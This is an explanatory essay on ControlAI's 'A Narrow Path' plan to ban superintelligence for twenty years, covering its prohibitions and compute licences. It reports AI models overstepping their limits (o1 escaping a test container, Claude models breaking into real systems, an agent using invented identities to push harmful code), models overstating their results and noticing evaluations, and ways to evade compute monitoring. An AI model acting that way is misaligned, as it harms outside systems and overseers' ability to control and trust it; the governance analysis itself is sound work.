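# Phase 0 of "A Narrow Path": ControlAI's proposal to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years

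## Where the plan came from and why it asks for twenty years

Phase 0 is the first stage of *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published in October 2024. The plan is meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass new laws and set up new regulators, which together should stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Two later phases cover international institutions and scientific research.

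Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category for non-profits that may lobby. The German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as ControlAI's main source of money in 2025. Bilge is a policy researcher at ControlAI. He describes himself as a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record at predicting events, and lists two AI treaty projects on his profile. Kasten works on policy and operations. In March 2025 he signed ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House that summarises much of Phase 0. The three announced the plan on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, on 7 October 2024.

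### What the plan means by superintelligence

Miotti explained the plan at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month. He defined superintelligence there as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and said that in many cases it could be smarter than all humans combined. The second standard is much higher than the first. The submission to the White House uses the first, under which no AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the page that introduces its later campaign, uses the second. On its current home page, ControlAI instead defines superintelligence by its power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation".

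*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets an even lower threshold. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine about as good as a competent person at most things would be illegal under the Act but well below the Direct Institutional Plan's limit. The submission's threshold is the relevant one for Phase 0 because ControlAI proposes that a regulator enforce it.

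Nobody can measure a system's intelligence directly, so *A Narrow Path* also proposes regulating AI by computing power. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, measures how much computing went into that model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a data centre can work. A data centre that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, performs 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives that as roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

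### The 2023 proposals

Much of Phase 0 goes back to two papers that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, then also at ControlAI, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) made the general case, and a companion paper drafted a treaty to cap computing globally.

Miotti and Wasil were criticizing the "responsible scaling policy", a set of voluntary rules under which an AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them larger. They objected that companies following such policies presume a model is safe until a test shows otherwise, whereas a builder of nuclear reactors has to demonstrate safety first. They also pointed out that a company could drop its policy if it judged a competitor reckless enough, and that nobody had a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for.

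In place of voluntary rules they wanted two thresholds. Above the lower one, a developer would have to convince regulators that extinction risk was acceptably low. Above the higher one, initially set at 10^24 FLOP, only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train a model. By Aguirre's figure that cap was a tenth of GPT-4's training run, so it would have barred companies from repeating a run OpenAI had already completed. Governments would also have needed a "kill switch", a rehearsed procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. They wanted most major AI powers to sign the treaty within twelve months of the summit. When *A Narrow Path* came out eleven months after the summit, no country had adopted such a cap.

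Phase 0 kept the thresholds, the burden of proof on developers and the power to shut systems down. It dropped MAGIC's exclusive right to build advanced AI, put national regulators in charge and left international institutions to the next phase. Licences replaced the flat cap. The largest addition was a set of prohibitions on certain kinds of AI, which apply regardless of how much computing power a developer uses.

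That addition addresses a weakness Miotti and Wasil had already seen in 2023. Better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so any fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. They proposed then that MAGIC would keep revising the number. By October 2024 Miotti no longer thought this was enough. He told the Future of Life Institute that computing was only a proxy for intelligence, and cited OpenAI's o1, which does much of its computing while answering a question and not during training, so a limit on training does not cover it. He wanted "defense in depth", meaning several kinds of rule, so that the others still work if one fails.

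### The argument for a prohibition

The case for Phase 0 starts from how little developers understand about the systems they build. They can forecast that a larger training run will yield a more capable model, but not which abilities will appear at which size. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before thermometers. He thinks methods for controlling AI are no more advanced. The usual method in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings reward some answers and penalise others. He likens it to training an animal with candy and a stick, because the trainer sees better behaviour but learns little about what goes on inside the animal or how it will act somewhere new.

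Several companies are nevertheless spending tens of billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence. If one of them holds back, the others carry on. Miotti finds it ironic that new companies keep entering the race promising to be more careful than the existing ones. Even a company that solved the control problem could not make its rivals use the solution, and a country that restricted all its own companies would still face the companies of other countries. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, a set of answers to questions from a webinar with Miotti, likewise objects that people who are sure they can build superintelligence safely assume that nobody else will build an unsafe one first.

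ControlAI concludes that states must prohibit superintelligence outright. Its paper *Designing the DIP* applies this reasoning to organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A test may reveal a danger, but it doesn't oblige a company to stop.

The plan's structure only partly closes a gap in this reasoning. Phase 0 consists of national laws, which are not enough if one country's restraint is not enough. Miotti answers that all the major AI powers would have to pass them. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust and sat on the webinar's panel, suggested in Wood's collection that a limited treaty should accompany Phase 0, followed by a stricter one.

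The plan sets four conditions for safety, which the White House submission lists under these names:

- No superintelligent AIs
- No unbounded AIs
- No environmental breakout
- No AIs improving AIs

Phase 1, "Stability", would create an international oversight system so that rogue developers and rivalry between states do not undo these measures. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would develop the science and engineering for powerful AI that stays under human control.

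### Why twenty years

Gus Docker, who hosted the interview, asked Miotti why the prohibition would last twenty years and not five or fifty. Miotti called the number "a forcing function". He said that policy proposals tend to be vague, and that a number makes their authors go through the measures and ask whether, with all of them in force, they would really expect no superintelligence for that long. He compared the exercise to a mathematical proof, rather than a general feeling that a measure would help a little.

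Miotti said the plan asks for twenty years because governments take time to act. New regulators, an agreement among the major powers and the beginnings of a science of intelligence might all be possible in less time, but such projects usually overrun and the authors did not want to miss the deadline. He added that people who know how long institutions take to build tend to find twenty years short.

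He also estimated that superintelligence would arrive in three to fifteen years without such measures. The three-year figure came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the fifteen-year figure from a case in which larger training runs stop producing gains and progress depends on better algorithms. Counted from October 2024, the range is 2027 to 2039. Twenty years is five years longer than even the slow case, and the forcing function depends on this. If the estimate had been 2060, almost any set of measures would have passed the plan's test.

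Later estimates fall near the early end of the range. ControlAI now warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Tom Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving expects it in two to three years. Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. If these estimates are right, passing the laws in time is a more pressing problem than deciding how long they should last.

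The twenty-year figure has drawn criticism from people who share ControlAI's fears. In its *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed a plan measured in decades rather than months, but was sceptical of any fixed period and preferred a halt until humanity is ready. Miotti's view seems close to this. He spoke of "at least 20 years", and he accepted Docker's suggestion that the number mainly gives people something to rally around. MIRI's objection would matter most if a legislature wrote twenty years into a statute as an expiry date. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a less demanding plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors, two of whom had written the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Larsen wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence so that it comes over "maybe a decade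 or so" instead of a single year, whereas Phase 0 would prevent it.

Miotti insists that other AI would keep advancing during the twenty years. At current rates, he expects it to automate the vast majority of labour, with work and education changing completely in five to ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the first safety condition. An economy in which machines do most jobs needs either a very large number of specialised systems or a few general ones close to human level, and the plan is meant to prevent the general ones. In its White House submission, ControlAI leans towards specialised systems. It recommends "tool" or "narrow" AI and treats AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do as already too dangerous to build.

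### How well the premises hold up

Soon after the announcement, a reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, checked whether evidence or reasoning backed each factual claim at the start of the plan's introduction, and found support for about half. Among the rest, the claim that AI can rival humanity relied on a 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test, and another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates without saying whose. The reader thought both might well be true. The supported claims were that companies speak of superintelligence as a matter of when, not if, and that scientists, executives and politicians acknowledge the risk of extinction. A second reader disputed the first of these, since the sources say only that superintelligence "could arrive" or that their authors expect it, and one source was an essay that an Anthropic employee had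 written in a personal capacity.

The check covered only the opening, and its author considered the result normal for advocacy. The result does limited damage to the argument, which requires only that companies are trying to build superintelligence, not that they are certain to succeed. But none of the four claims concerns the argument's most important premise, that superintelligence built today would by default kill everyone. Miotti states this as his belief and grants that others doubt it. Irving, in Reed's account, thinks the leading companies' plans for control could work, but is alarmed because nobody has a strong argument that they will. This weaker claim is still enough to justify Phase 0 if one accepts the 2023 rule that developers must show their systems to be safe, but not if one thinks critics must first show them to be dangerous.

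Some people accept the danger but draw the opposite conclusion. MIRI reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the same month that a coalition of democracies should race to build smarter-than-human AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied that this would be "a suicide race", because we are closer to being able to build such systems than to being able to control them. Their disagreement depends on the first premise, because a lead over rivals is worth having only if the winner can control what it has built.

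### The charge of authoritarianism

Docker told Miotti that the first objection people raise is to the authoritarian control institutions would have if they decided what everyone on earth may develop. Many find that degree of control unacceptable, he said, and some would rather run the risk of superintelligence.

Miotti replied that the world already lives with such limits. Nobody may build a nuclear bomb or a biological weapon in the backyard, and few people regard this as tyranny. He admitted that safety means moving more slowly. But he argued that once dangerous AI has spread to every household, only far more intrusive surveillance could keep it in check, so anyone who values privacy should want controls early, while there is little to watch. He thinks advanced AI is about as easy to monitor as uranium, because it depends on large, expensive data centres and on chips from a small number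 of suppliers.

The comparison works best for the largest training runs, where inspectors would deal with only a few companies. It works less well for prohibitions that apply at any size, because enforcing those could mean inspecting research that doesn't need a large data centre. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also let five states keep their arsenals, whereas Phase 0 would not allow anyone to have superintelligence, including the governments that enforce the ban.

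A member of the webinar's audience worried that if governments deal with safety first and leave the balance of power for later, one or two states or people might by then have entrenched their rule for decades. Whitfield answered, in Wood's collection, that work on the two phases can overlap, and that governments that had managed to stop the race would be able to stand up to the large technology companies. He expected that to be difficult, "but not dystopic".

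## What Phase 0 would prohibit

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for lawmakers in any country, states the four safety conditions as prohibitions. ControlAI also wrote an American version with the same title. A developer who broke a prohibition could lose its licences or be prosecuted. ControlAI proposes the prohibitions as the thresholds of unacceptable risk that governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul agreed to identify. Each prohibition is one sentence long, so Miotti's examples in his Future of Life Institute interview are the best guide to what it covers.

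### Superintelligence

The first prohibition is "AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks." It would ban a system that is better than people at nearly everything. The phrase "in general tasks" exempts narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is superhuman at that one job. ControlAI doesn't specify which tasks count as general, or whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert in each field.

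These omissions are more serious because models' abilities had become very uneven by late 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. A few weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's work.

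These were different models, but a court would probably find the same uneven abilities in any one of them. A prosecutor could cite original mathematics that no human had managed, while the defence cited a poor research article. Both would be right about the facts, and a judge could not use the sentence in the brief to choose between them.

Courts do interpret vague words. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* describes a dispute over an American law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy applied the law to motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. Under the Chevron doctrine, the court accepted the department's reading because the law was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, so American judges now decide for themselves what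 an ambiguous law means. Horsepower is also much easier to measure than intelligence. LawAI notes elsewhere that lawmakers who cannot state a rule's purpose exactly often use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. ControlAI does the same by having the regulator set benchmarks and computing thresholds.

If a legislature expressly let the regulator define "general tasks", a court would have a definition to apply. Otherwise, a conviction seems likely only when a system outperforms people by so much that nobody disputes it, and by then the prohibition would have failed.

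Gideon Daniel Giftson T reached a similar view of the plan's drafting in a 2025 hackathon project, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. He began by correcting vague definitions and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. He proposed a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would also ban every leading chatbot.

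The prohibition would also be harder to apply if superintelligence weren't a single system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how it might emerge from many AI agents, either run by one operator or competing in a market with nobody in charge. Each agent could stay below human level in general tasks while the group went far beyond it. ControlAI's wording might cover agents run by one operator, if a court treated the group as one system. If the agents were competing in a market, it is hard to say which company would have broken the law.

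### AIs improving AIs

Miotti regards this prohibition as necessary because the others depend on it. If an AI can improve itself or another AI, a regulator's limits on the original may not hold for its successor. The improvements could also come too fast for people to follow. This process, in which an AI builds a better AI that then builds a better one still, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody yet has even a clear framework for thinking about where it would lead.

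According to the brief, AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that humans did not write directly. Taken literally, that covers a great deal of harmless software. "A Narrow Path" therefore coins the term "found system" for an AI that people obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it themselves. ChatGPT is a found system because its developers wrote a training program that adjusted billions of numbers until the model's answers were good. Nobody chose the individual numbers or can tell what they do by looking at them.

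Under the narrower rule that Miotti describes, no found system may improve another found system. The rule needs both conditions. A ban on any improvement made by a found system would stop people from asking ChatGPT to fix a hand-written chess program. A ban on any improvement to a found system could outlaw training altogether, because ordinary hand-written software carries out the optimisation. The brief's word "particularly" implies that hand-written AI is also covered, only with less emphasis, so a legislature that copied the brief would pass a wider law than the one Miotti defends.

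Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting would be allowed, even if the people in the meeting are AI developers. So would using AI to design chips, although better chips speed up AI as well. Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti didn't say clearly whether that would be prohibited. He said that such help lies on a spectrum, that it becomes more dangerous as people delegate more of the work, and that courts would settle the edge cases.

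#### Too unpopular or too weak

In a comment on the LessWrong post announcing "A Narrow Path", one reader wrote that this condition did not belong in the plan because it addressed few dangers that the other three missed, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the definition of found systems confined the rule to a very small part of all AI activity and did not affect most software. The reader answered that the rule was still onerous because nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, consists of found systems.

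Each side was partly right. The definition covers nearly all useful AI, but the rule restricts only the use of AI to build another AI. Most ChatGPT users don't do this, so almost all of the burden would fall on the companies that do.

That burden has grown sharply since 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026), an article on Google DeepMind's own account of its progress in October, reports that AI now writes most of the laboratory's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its overall progress. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the documentation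 for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the laboratory's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Miotti's test is whether one model "considerably" helps to build the next. A regulator could quote Kavukcuoglu to argue that DeepMind's models meet this test, and the company's lawyers could cite the October figures in response.

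Models are still poor at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen's full report adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% and that the models' write-ups overstated their results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected the research in both cases.

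These results suggest that a runaway process without people has not begun. The prohibition would still apply almost as widely, because engineering help from AI is enough to break it. Laboratories would have to stop using AI to write training code, create datasets for new models and tune their performance. Even the human technique in Epoch's test might be illegal, because it has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The rule might also stop AI from helping with safety research, if making a successor more controllable counts as improving it. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on how developers might control what AI systems want, depends on such help, which its author hopes will greatly speed up the science involved.

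#### Where else to draw the line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes AI-assisted research from fully autonomous research and treats only the latter as the danger. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which together equal a million researchers. A ban on fully autonomous research alone would barely affect today's laboratories.

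The drawback is that partial help adds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process roughly as epidemiologists model a disease, using a number for how much each improvement contributes to further ones. If that number is below one, the feedback dies away and there is no intelligence explosion. Even then, AI in the model reaches both human level and superintelligence sooner than it would without feedback, and the effect is larger for more distant thresholds. The thresholds are only illustrative, so the model doesn't show how many years are at stake. But it supports Miotti's choice to restrict considerable help, and not only full automation.

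A regulator would struggle to measure either. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and one called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters found "autonomous self-improvement" hard to define, and another researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the explosion people fear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found no agreed method for evaluating self-improvement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

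The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional rule. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Companies could accept this more easily, since it would not affect them until they crossed a threshold. But somebody would have to notice the crossing in time, and incentives are weaker than a prohibition. The LessWrong reader's dilemma has therefore become more acute since 2024. The full rule would now disrupt the daily work of every leading laboratory, while a rule that spared that work would permit much of the acceleration Miotti wants to prevent. Kavukcuoglu's interview weakens the reader's other complaint, that the rule addresses little of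 importance.

### Breaking out

Under the brief, AI systems must not "be able to" escape the computing environment that their developer has set for them. Miotti explains why by comparing it to a prison cell, which is useless if the prisoner can open the door. AI systems also must not reach outside systems or networks, even with permission, where the regulator considers the extent of the access "unsafe by design". The American version omits "be able to", so it prohibits escape but not the ability to escape. The general version is much stricter and matches what Miotti told Docker, which is that an AI company should have to show that its model cannot break out, and should withdraw the model if it can't remove or constrain that ability.

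Miotti's example of an AI breaking out was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. During a test, o1 had to solve a computer-security puzzle that turned out to be broken. It gained access to the machine running the puzzle, started a new copy and solved that. It never left OpenAI's server, and people disagreed about whether it had broken out. Miotti counted it as crossing one layer of protection, and wanted independent inspectors to rule on such cases instead of the companies. This prohibition would clearly not cover a program that reads medical scans and has no means of running code.

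Docker suggested that companies hardly need a law here, since no hedge fund wants its trading model to escape its limits and break the law. Miotti replied that companies under competitive pressure will also be tempted to give an AI access to everything, because it can then do more for them.

Developers have since routinely given agents access to email, calendars, web browsers and company databases. All of these can be external systems, and the user's consent is no defence under the brief. The regulator would have to judge whether the "degree or scope" of an ordinary office assistant's access makes it illegal. ControlAI sets out no criteria for that judgment, so the regulator could ban most agents on the market or allow them all.

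Events in 2026 show why somebody might want such a power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) adds that OpenAI models also reached real systems during tests, and reports a separate case from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had set unusually few restrictions, and an agent from Anthropic used invented identities to try to trick a real programmer into accepting harmful code. No known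 harm resulted.

Strictly speaking, the models in Anthropic's four cases did not escape, because the way out was already open, but they would still have violated the second half of the prohibition, on access to outside systems. The general brief's wording also sensibly places responsibility on the company. If a model must not be able to get out, a company that leaves it connected by mistake has broken the rule before the model does anything.

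The British case is more awkward for ControlAI because an AI safety institute was running the test, and ControlAI wants governments to turn these institutes into the regulators that would enforce the prohibitions. The brief has no exemption for testing, but a workable law would need one, with strict conditions, because testing whether a model would attack outside systems involves some risk that it will.

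### Unbounded AI

AI developers cannot calculate a model's abilities before building it, whereas engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear. Miotti calls such a system unbounded and says its developers may still be discovering new abilities a year after its release. ControlAI would prohibit developing or deploying any AI without a safety case, which the general brief defines as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". (A misplaced negative in the American version reverses the meaning.) These capabilities would be ones that a country considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

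The developer of a neural network that detects cancer can be confident that it won't hack anything, because it was trained only on medical images, outputs only a line of text and has no way to run code. Similar reasoning applies to AlphaFold, which outputs only protein structures. A general model is trained on much of the internet, writes software and uses other programs, so its developer can't rule out hacking from its design.

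Docker took this to mean that "unbounded" was another word for "general", but Miotti disagreed. He thinks that developers could bound a general model but that nobody has done so yet. A company might show, for instance, that its training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from other material. Or it might learn to understand a model's internal workings well enough to prove what the model can't do. *Bounded AI might be viable* defends a similar idea. The system would be capable enough for the work people want from it but deliberately incapable in the ways that would make it dangerous, so the limits would hold even if it schemed against its developers.

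Both of these proposals concern what a model is unable to do. The brief's definition is easier to meet because it requires only an argument that the AI "won't use" a dangerous capability. A company could try to meet it with a model that knows how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to explain how. The company's main evidence would be the model's behaviour in tests.

That evidence has become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also behave worse, as in Anthropic's four incidents, where the models attacked real systems after being told that nothing around them was real. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,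 argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Such access might eventually support a safety case, but Apollo wanted it to keep evaluations up to date, a much more modest aim than proving what a model won't do.

On this evidence, no leading general model would pass in late 2026. A company might meet the requirement for a single danger by leaving a subject out of the training data, as in Miotti's chemistry example. Hacking is much harder to leave out because it uses the same skills as the programming that customers pay for. The safety case would also be hard to make because ControlAI wants it before development, when by Miotti's own account the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do.

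The prohibition on unbounded AI is therefore the strictest of the four, and would take effect long before anyone came close to superintelligence. A regulator that applied it as written would have to withdraw ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini until their developers could make an argument that nobody yet knows how to make. That is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that other AI would keep advancing.

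## Licences tied to computing power and the regulators who would enforce them

Alongside the four prohibitions, Phase 0 has licences that depend mainly on how much computing power a company uses.

### Why computing power

Miotti called computing power the best available proxy for intelligence in his Future of Life Institute interview. As his comparison with uranium suggests, it is also unusually easy to monitor, mainly because so few companies can make the chips. A government can watch those companies much more easily than everyone who might think of a better algorithm. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of these chips.

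Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that ControlAI preferred computing power to a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, because computing power is easier to monitor. ControlAI was more hopeful about measuring the amount and quality of training data, but left that for later. There is no standard way to measure either.

Miotti also wants a direct test of general intelligence, in case a breakthrough produces a very capable model from little computing power. Governments would give AI systems the same tasks as people who work remotely. A system that did better than those people would count as having crossed a computing threshold, regardless of how much computing power its training had used. Miotti didn't say whether it would then need a licence or be illegal. The result would also depend on which workers the government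 chose. Epoch AI ran a small test of this kind with tasks from its own office. The models fell short, but they might have done better against translators or customer-service staff. Regulators can also only test a finished model, so a developer might not discover that it had needed a licence until after it had built the model.

### The three licences

ControlAI proposes one licence for training a model, another for running a data centre and another for building on a licensed model.

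A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", but it gives their developers extra duties rather than requiring them to get permission. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty with Wasil was much stricter; according to Scholefield and colleagues, its lower threshold was 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the new one.

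Applicants would submit a detailed plan for limiting risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. In the general brief, the plan has to match the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit, which were much like the responsible scaling policies that Miotti and Wasil had criticised. A licence would remove one of their objections, since a company could no longer drop its policy when a competitor looked reckless. But ControlAI sets no standard for an adequate plan, and the regulator would have little good evidence for judging one. In the British version of the brief, ControlAI wants the AI Security Institute to issue the licences. Scholefield and colleagues quote the institute as saying in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

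Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, so that nobody could rent a large amount of computing anonymously. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a hundred of them are enough to reach this low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a hundred fit inside a 12-metre container and draw about 100 kilowatts. They cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more power than that. Many of these contain few or no AI chips, but the licence would still cover plenty of universities and ordinary firms.

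The application licence would affect the most businesses, because so many build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Approval would be automatic unless a product significantly increased the model's capabilities, so most applicants would only have to fill in a form. In the American brief, ControlAI adds that applicants must declare the product's purpose and economic sector, and get any approval that the sector's regulator requires. This is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general model and seeking approval for one narrow use. The licence would do little about models with published weights (the numbers that make a model work), because anyone can download and modify them without applying.

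### How long it would take to break the rules

The general, American and British briefs give the same figures of 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s as the April 2025 edition of "A Narrow Path", whose thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate. The plan would also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and data centres above 10^19 FLOP/s, two limits that the briefs leave out.

Miotti had described a cap on data centres in October 2024, without giving a number. He compared it to nuclear "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break its commitments. With a cap, anyone who wanted to train an illegally large model would need years or would have to smuggle in more chips.

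The thresholds do give that result. An unlicensed data centre running at 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, about 3.2 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP, and one at the upper limit would need the same time to perform 10^27 FLOP. Chips don't run at full speed in practice, so the real times would be longer. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the same two limits on training but allows data centres ten times as fast, so the same calculation gives 116 days.

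Better methods would shorten these times quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computing provides, grows about sixfold a year. Two years of that growth would cut the computing needed for the same capability 36-fold, and the unlicensed data centre would finish in about 32 days. An offender who waited a year for better methods and then trained for six months would finish in 18 months, less than half the time of one who started at once.

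This calculation assumes a constant average rate, but progress is uneven, and a developer working in secret might not have the leading companies' methods. A sixfold yearly gain also could not last for twenty years, because it would reduce 10^25 FLOP to about three billion operations, fewer than a phone can perform in a second. But even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold ineffective. If efficiency doubled each year, after twenty years the unlicensed data centre would need less than two minutes.

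A developer could also link several small data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training algorithms need less communication between chips, which makes it practical to spread a run over several sites. They expect this to make illegal training harder to detect and shut down. In principle, a hundred data centres just below the licence threshold could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. Docker raised this possibility in 2024, and Miotti replied that training over the internet was inefficient, which is becoming less true, and that countries should sanction anyone who tried it.

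### The objection from better algorithms

One reader of the announcement by Miotti and colleagues considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from improving algorithms. The objection has since gained further support from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and some of those had advanced the frontier.

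Kaplan's figure is a bigger problem for Phase 0's ban on large training runs than for its licences. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP would still need a licence, because the threshold is 10^25, but it would use less than a tenth of the computing needed to trigger the ban. Anthropic has therefore built some of the world's most capable models without coming near the limit that is meant to restrain general intelligence. Kaplan added that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas, so a cap on data centres might also slow the search for better algorithms. ControlAI hasn't estimated by how much.

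The training licence also does not cover the computing that models such as o1 do while answering a question. Miotti admitted that this "challenges" the regulation of computing but denied that it "invalidates" such regulation. The compute licence helps somewhat, because a data centre needs one whatever its chips are doing. But the data centre's operator would learn only the customer's identity from a customer check, and could still know little about what the customer's model was doing.

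One of ControlAI's two main replies is that the regulator can change the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty had countries meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise it every couple of months.

A lower threshold is harder to enforce. To restore the original 3.2 years after two years of sixfold progress, the regulator would have to license anyone with about three H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In their sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which perform about 10^19 FLOP/s. Phase 0's ban would therefore start at about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, and its licence requirement would start at a size a hundred times smaller.

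A national regulator has better tools than satellites, including sales records, electricity bills and inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking each chip from the factory would keep working even at low thresholds. In their comparison, "A Narrow Path" includes a register of where chips are but lacks production tracking and whistleblower protection, which would both help to find hidden chips.

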